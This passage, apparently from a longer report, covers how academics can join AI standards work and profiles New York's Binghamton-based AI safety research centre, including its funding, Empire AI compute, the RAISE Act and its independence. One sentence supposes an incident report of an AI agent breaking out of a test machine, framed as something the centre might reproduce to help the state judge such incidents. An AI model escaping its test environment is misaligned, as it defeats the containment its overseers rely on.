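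Other bodies give academics larger discounts. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, charged universities 3,975 Swiss francs a year, an eighth of the full rate, according to an older price list, *Membership fees*. MLCommons offers individuals free membership, subject to board approval, and lets them join all its working groups, according to its *Get Involved* page. An academic could therefore help shape benchmarks that MLCommons then takes to ISO.

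Regional universities could also save money by sharing a seat. The Boost Foundation, which supports the programming language C++, lets individuals join the language's standards committee through its INCITS membership for free. They can attend online or in person but pay for their own travel. Several universities could do the same by forming a non-profit group and naming a professor from each as a representative. They would share one vote, but they could divide up the reading, and a busy exam period at one university would not put the vote at risk.

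Remote meetings save about $17,000 a year in the estimate above, far more than a fee waiver, because they remove both the fares and the days away. However, remote participants miss informal conversations, such as those over dinner, where people attending in person can settle disagreements. A company can send someone to the meeting and have colleagues follow other working groups from home, while a university usually has one person for everything. Although each organisation has only one vote, a company with more staff can still read more drafts.

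Travel grants help with that problem, but they pay for fares and hotels, not the professor's time. The EU has gone further with StandICT.eu, a programme that funds European experts to do standards work. A similar American grant would be more useful to a teaching college if it also paid for a replacement teacher.

Academics may find it harder to get credit for standards work than to fund it. Universities promote people mainly for papers, grants and teaching, and an ISO standard doesn't carry its authors' names. INCITS's public membership list names only organisations, and only members can see most of its working documents. A professor could spend three years improving a standard and have almost nothing to show a promotion committee. INCITS gives awards for service and merit, which might help a little.

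Comments on NIST's drafts leave a better record because they are public, and NIST says it may acknowledge significant contributions to the documentation draft in the final version. A professor in the NIST consortium's TEVV task group has to be more careful, because the consortium restricts what members can say about their work.

Professors can also do research that a standard needs and publish it as a normal paper, whether or not a committee ever uses the result. NIST considers test methods ready for standards now, but thinks datasets for testing need more scientific work first. A regional university with a good set of questions on pesticides or aircraft maintenance could study which kinds of question best predict dangerous advice.

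Procedure puts people off too. A newcomer has to learn the difference between a zero draft, a committee draft and an enquiry draft, and which of several committees is voting on each one. INCITS lets members start by just monitoring the work, according to one of its older notices, and the trial meeting is free. These are sensible ways to begin, but neither gives a newcomer someone to explain the procedure. An experienced member from another university could do that in a few hours.

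None of these organisations appears to have published a before-and-after count of academic participation, so it is hard to say which remedy works. NIST could start with the zero drafts, recording which universities commented, where they are and whether it adopted their suggestions, then check how many later joined the INCITS committee.

The easiest way for a professor to take part now is to comment on NIST's draft guidance. NIST (2026) is taking comments until 18 December on a draft that defines types of attack on AI systems and is meant to inform later standards. The comment period is longer for NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), the draft guide on harmful uses of AI. A chemist at a teaching college could read it over the winter break and point out where a proposed test would give misleading results.

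Someone ready for a longer commitment could consider INCITS 594, a planned American standard on the risks of frontier AI. ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) called for participants in June. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by leading AI developers, supports the project, and its director said the standard would help risk management keep "pace with the technology itself". The developers know these systems best but have an interest in how strict the standard is, so the committee would benefit from academic members too.

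## New York's state-funded testing centre at Binghamton

University groups that want to test AI systems usually have to get money, computers and staff from different places. New York State is trying to provide all three through the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research, based at Binghamton University. Binghamton is a public research university with more than 18,000 students, hours from New York City. The centre launched as a statewide body on 10 November 2026, so there is much more to report about its plans than its results.

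### From campus centre to statewide network

Governor Kathy Hochul announced the centre in January 2026. Donors led by Tom Secunda, a Binghamton graduate who co-founded the financial data company Bloomberg, gave $30 million, according to the State University of New York's *Governor Hochul Launches the Nation’s First Independent AI Research Center* (2026). The university system, which includes Binghamton, added $25 million in capital funding.

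The $30 million gift pays for people, and the $25 million from the state is for a building and equipment. Binghamton University's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Center for AI Responsibility and Research* calls the state money "proposed" and says the centre will use a temporary building while the university lobbies for state funding to build a permanent one. New York's budget, passed in May, included money for research buildings on SUNY campuses, but SUNY (2026) did not mention the Binghamton centre in its statement on the budget. Binghamton may not have updated its page, but the $55 million that officials quote is still better read as the gift plus a less certain state contribution.

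In January the plan was for a centre on one campus, with a national search for a director and staff, but by November the state had turned it into a network. SUNY's *Governor Hochul Declares NY Will Lead the Nation in AI Science* (2026) names two interim co-directors, Greg Morrisett of Cornell Tech and Jeannette Wing of Columbia University, who will bring together more than 80 scientists from across the state.

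The 80 scientists will stay at their own institutions, which is much quicker than persuading them to move. A computer scientist in Rochester, for example, could keep the same job and students, log in to the state's shared computers in Buffalo, and work on a test with colleagues at Columbia or Binghamton. The state does not appear to have published the scientists' names, how much time they will give, or how the directors will choose projects.

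The centre's main task is to test frontier models independently. CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* (2026) lists questions for these tests, such as whether people can manipulate a system and whether it can produce dangerous results or compromise privacy. The centre also plans to develop measurements and standards, train researchers and advise policymakers. According to *New York launches AI safety research center at Binghamton University* (2026), the centre will recruit nationally in areas that include the mathematical limits of AI, hardware security, biosecurity and formal verification (mathematically proving that a system behaves as specified).

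### Empire AI's computers

The computers belong to Empire AI, a consortium that Hochul proposed in 2024. Two of its ten members are public systems, SUNY and the City University of New York (CUNY), and six are private universities: Columbia, Cornell, New York University, Rochester, Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute and Rochester Institute of Technology. The other two are the Flatiron Institute, a research centre, and the Icahn School of Medicine. The computers are at the University at Buffalo, another SUNY campus.

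The original plan for Empire AI called for $275 million from the state and $25 million from each of four private universities, according to StateScoop's *New York governor Hochul proposes AI research center*. Public and private funding has since passed $500 million, according to SUNY's *Governor Hochul Announces Empire AI Beta Fully Online* (2026). The Simons Foundation, a charity that funds science, helped pay for the first machine and covered CUNY's $25 million share.

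That first machine, Alpha, began operating in October 2024 and now has 192 GPUs. Beta, which cost $40 million and came fully online in August 2026, has 288 newer ones. The much larger Gamma is still to come. An early Empire AI fact sheet said the full computing centre would be completed in 2026, but Hochul broke ground only on 19 November 2026, and Columbia University's *Empire AI* now gives early 2028 as the completion date.

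Empire AI measures computing time in service units. An hour on an Alpha GPU uses one unit, and an hour on a Beta GPU uses two. Each institution gets 700,000 units a year, enough to run about 40 Beta GPUs continuously. A unit costs 50 cents, so a Beta GPU costs $1 an hour, compared with the $2.50 assumed earlier for a commercial service.

A new project at Columbia can initially request up to 2,000 units. Testing an open-weight model with a trillion parameters would take two of Alpha's eight-GPU machines and use 16 units an hour, so the allocation would last 125 hours, or about five days. The full price would be $1,000, half of which Columbia pays for its own staff. Five days is plenty for a question-and-answer test, but tests of agents could take longer.

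The centre will have to share these machines with many other projects. Alpha has supported more than 130, and over 300 were waiting to use Beta when it opened. Researchers can pay double to use a priority queue, which might be worthwhile just after a company releases a model. The state does not appear to have reserved any time for safety testing.

Security could be a bigger problem. Empire AI is not yet certified to hold sensitive data such as identifiable medical records, though Columbia expects part of Beta to be ready by early 2027. A company would probably want at least that much protection before putting an unreleased model on a shared computer, as would anyone storing dangerous answers about chemical weapons.

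### What the RAISE Act requires

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 after agreeing changes with the legislature. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she had complained that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The final version, signed in March 2026, is closer to California's frontier AI law.

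The law firm Davis Polk describes two tiers of duties. Developers of frontier models must publish information about those models and report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. Large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework, a document explaining how they manage their models' risks.

The first version of New York's RAISE Act defined a large developer by its computing. The final version uses revenue instead, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains, and National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) gives the agreed threshold as $500 million. A small company with a very capable model would therefore be exempt from the heavier duties.

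Large developers also have to file a disclosure statement every two years and help pay for the office that regulates them, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The office, part of the state's Department of Financial Services, can write further rules. Pipe Dream, Binghamton's student newspaper, reported in January that a first violation could bring a fine of up to $1 million.

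### Access to unreleased models

These duties concern documents, incident reports and fees, and none requires a company to give the centre a model before release. The bill as introduced would have made large developers hire outside auditors, which might have given a university centre access to models, but MultiState notes that an amendment removed the requirement. The Department of Financial Services may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements", but a power to demand information probably doesn't include a power to demand a working model.

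The centre could instead negotiate access with the companies, as CAISI has done. Neither the centre nor the state appears to have announced such an agreement, so for now "independent testing" is limited to models that the public can already use or download.

The new law may still make those tests more useful, because from January large developers will have published their safety frameworks, and the centre's researchers could check whether the public models behave as the frameworks claim. For example, if a company promised that its model would refuse to help with hacking, the researchers could write several hundred requests for such help and count how often the model gave it.

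Incident reports could be another source of work. The centre has agreed to work with DIGIT, the state office that is opening a registration portal for large developers. If DIGIT received a report of an AI agent breaking out of a test machine, it could ask the centre to try to reproduce the problem. That would help the state judge how serious the incident was, provided the model was publicly available or the company cooperated.

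### How much of it is in Binghamton

The centre is in a temporary building at Binghamton, and its permanent building will also be there if the state pays for it. Binghamton University's *New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* lists "recruiting and retaining top talent to Binghamton" among the centre's main aims. The university does not appear to have published how many posts or student places that means, or how much of the $30 million it will spend on its own campus.

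The gift can't pay for 80 full research groups. The table uses the costs of the small evaluation group budgeted earlier, which came to $450,000 a year with overhead, but the first two rows leave overhead out.

| What the centre pays for | Yearly cost | How long $30 million lasts |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the time of 80 professors | $3.6 million | About 8 years |
| The same, plus one doctoral student each | $8 million | Under 4 years |
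| 10 small evaluation groups | $4.5 million | Nearly 7 years |
| 80 small evaluation groups | $36 million | 10 months |

The state has also promised some operating support, which would add to the money available, but the directors will still have to choose between paying many people a little and paying a few groups properly. Ten full groups, at $4.5 million a year, would be a serious testing programme, since that is nearly half of CAISI's budget. But Binghamton would gain little except the building if most of those groups were in New York City.

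Binghamton University is already hiring for work on AI, but not for the centre. The university's *Tenure-Track Assistant/Associate Professor AI and Society* advertised posts in its computing school starting in September 2026, with AI safety among the possible subjects. The school also advertised for someone to lead a research course on AI and society for about 30 first-year students. A separate group of four posts in mathematics, statistics and physics includes work on the theory of AI. People in these jobs might later join the centre's projects.

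Other upstate campuses benefit mainly through Empire AI. Buffalo has the machines and the construction work, and will heat its buildings with waste heat from Gamma. Five of Empire AI's ten members are in New York City, and four are upstate if Cornell is counted in Ithaca. The tenth, SUNY, has campuses across the state.

By February 2026 Binghamton had ten approved projects on Alpha, according to Binghamton University's *Binghamton receives largest academic gift in University history to establish AI center* (2026). That is about 8 percent of the projects the machine has supported. Its future share is harder to estimate. If SUNY gets one standard allocation and divides it equally among its four research universities, Binghamton will have the equivalent of about ten Beta GPUs running all year. It may get more, because the state has also paid to expand SUNY's access.

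Colleges that mainly teach get much less money. SUNY Oneonta, about an hour from Binghamton, will receive $150,000 of Empire AI money through a partnership with the University at Albany, CNHI reports. Oneonta's partnership with Binghamton provides training and access to research but no direct funding. The training is for a short qualification in using AI at work, so it won't by itself prepare anyone to evaluate a frontier model.

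### Leaders from New York City

Both interim directors work in the New York City hub, Morrisett as dean of Cornell Tech and Wing as head of research at Columbia. They are well-known computer scientists, which will probably help the centre recruit staff and get a hearing from AI companies. Wing also knows the computing side well from serving on Empire AI's board.

Binghamton would have struggled to start a programme this broad alone. Its FAQ gives five examples of its professors' AI research: detection of AI-generated content, the security of large models, online abuse, misinformation, and robots for visually impaired people. Only the work on large models is close to frontier testing. The list is incomplete, but it may explain why the state looked elsewhere for people who could lead such work.

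The drawback is that directors can influence a lot in a centre's first year, including which risks it studies, which of the 80 scientists get money and perhaps who gets the permanent top job. Columbia's announcement, republished in Newsroom America as *Columbia's Jeannette Wing Named Interim Co-Director of New York's AI Safety Research* (2026), describes the appointment as placing Columbia "at the center" of the state's work on AI safety, even though the testing centre is in Binghamton.

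Training also risks becoming concentrated in New York City. If the best-funded projects are at Columbia and Cornell Tech, the students and postdoctoral researchers on them will live and make their contacts in the city. Binghamton could end up hosting conferences while the field's jobs are elsewhere.

Leadership from an AI hub seems reasonable at first, because a new centre needs people whom companies and other scientists already trust. It would be harder to defend permanently. Much depends on where the next director and the new staff are based. A permanent director in Binghamton with a dozen colleagues would give the city an AI safety group that could survive the departure of any one professor.

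### Independence from donors, the state and companies

Officials have called the centre "independent" since January, but it relies heavily on one donor and one government.

Secunda led the gift that pays for the staff and also chairs the board of Empire AI, which supplies the computers. Wing was still on the same board in June 2026, according to *Empire AI Newsletter, June 2026* (Keshav, 2026). There is no sign that Secunda has tried to influence the research, and Bloomberg is not one of the leading frontier developers. But a director who disagreed with Secunda would be disagreeing with both the centre's main donor and the chair of its computing supplier.

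The state has influence too. The interim directors are assembling their scientists "at the Governor's direction", in SUNY's words, and Binghamton still wants state money for the permanent building. SUNY has already attached one condition to its capital funding, requiring Binghamton to change its branding to match the rest of the system, although that change won't distort anyone's research.

Testing AI that the state itself uses would be politically much harder for the centre than testing a company in California. In January, Hochul said the centre would give New Yorkers confidence in AI "particularly in public sector applications". If its researchers found that a state agency's system wrongly rejected benefit claims, they would have to publish a finding that embarrassed the government paying for their laboratory.

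The centre also plans to work with industry, and it invited industry partners to its first conference. If it gets early access to models, it will depend on companies' goodwill to keep that access. Its computers also create a small conflict of interest, since Nvidia makes the chips and hardware security is one of the planned research areas. Buying a company's products is different from accepting its money, though, and almost any large AI computer would raise the same issue.

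The centre could deal with much of this by publishing rules that require it to disclose gifts and company access agreements, let researchers publish without approval from the donor or the governor's office, and stop anyone with a financial interest in a model from choosing the tests. It does not appear to have published such rules yet.

### Results so far

The centre held its first conference in Binghamton from 12 to 14 November, two days after the statewide launch. Binghamton University's *Fall Summit* describes an invitation-only meeting of researchers, government officials and companies, meant to start collaborations. According to Targeted News Service, the university said afterwards that the event had helped sharpen the centre's focus and that a new co-director considered Binghamton "primed to lead innovation". Visiting directors tend to speak well of their hosts, so the comment is weak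 evidence of whether Binghamton is ready to lead.

Binghamton University's *Press Releases from the Center of AI Responsibility and Research* lists two items about the gift, one about the statewide launch and one about the conference. None reports a test of an AI system, which is understandable because the centre launched less than a month ago and writing and checking a good set of questions can take months. Beta is the only major part that is both new and finished, and it was built for researchers of every kind.
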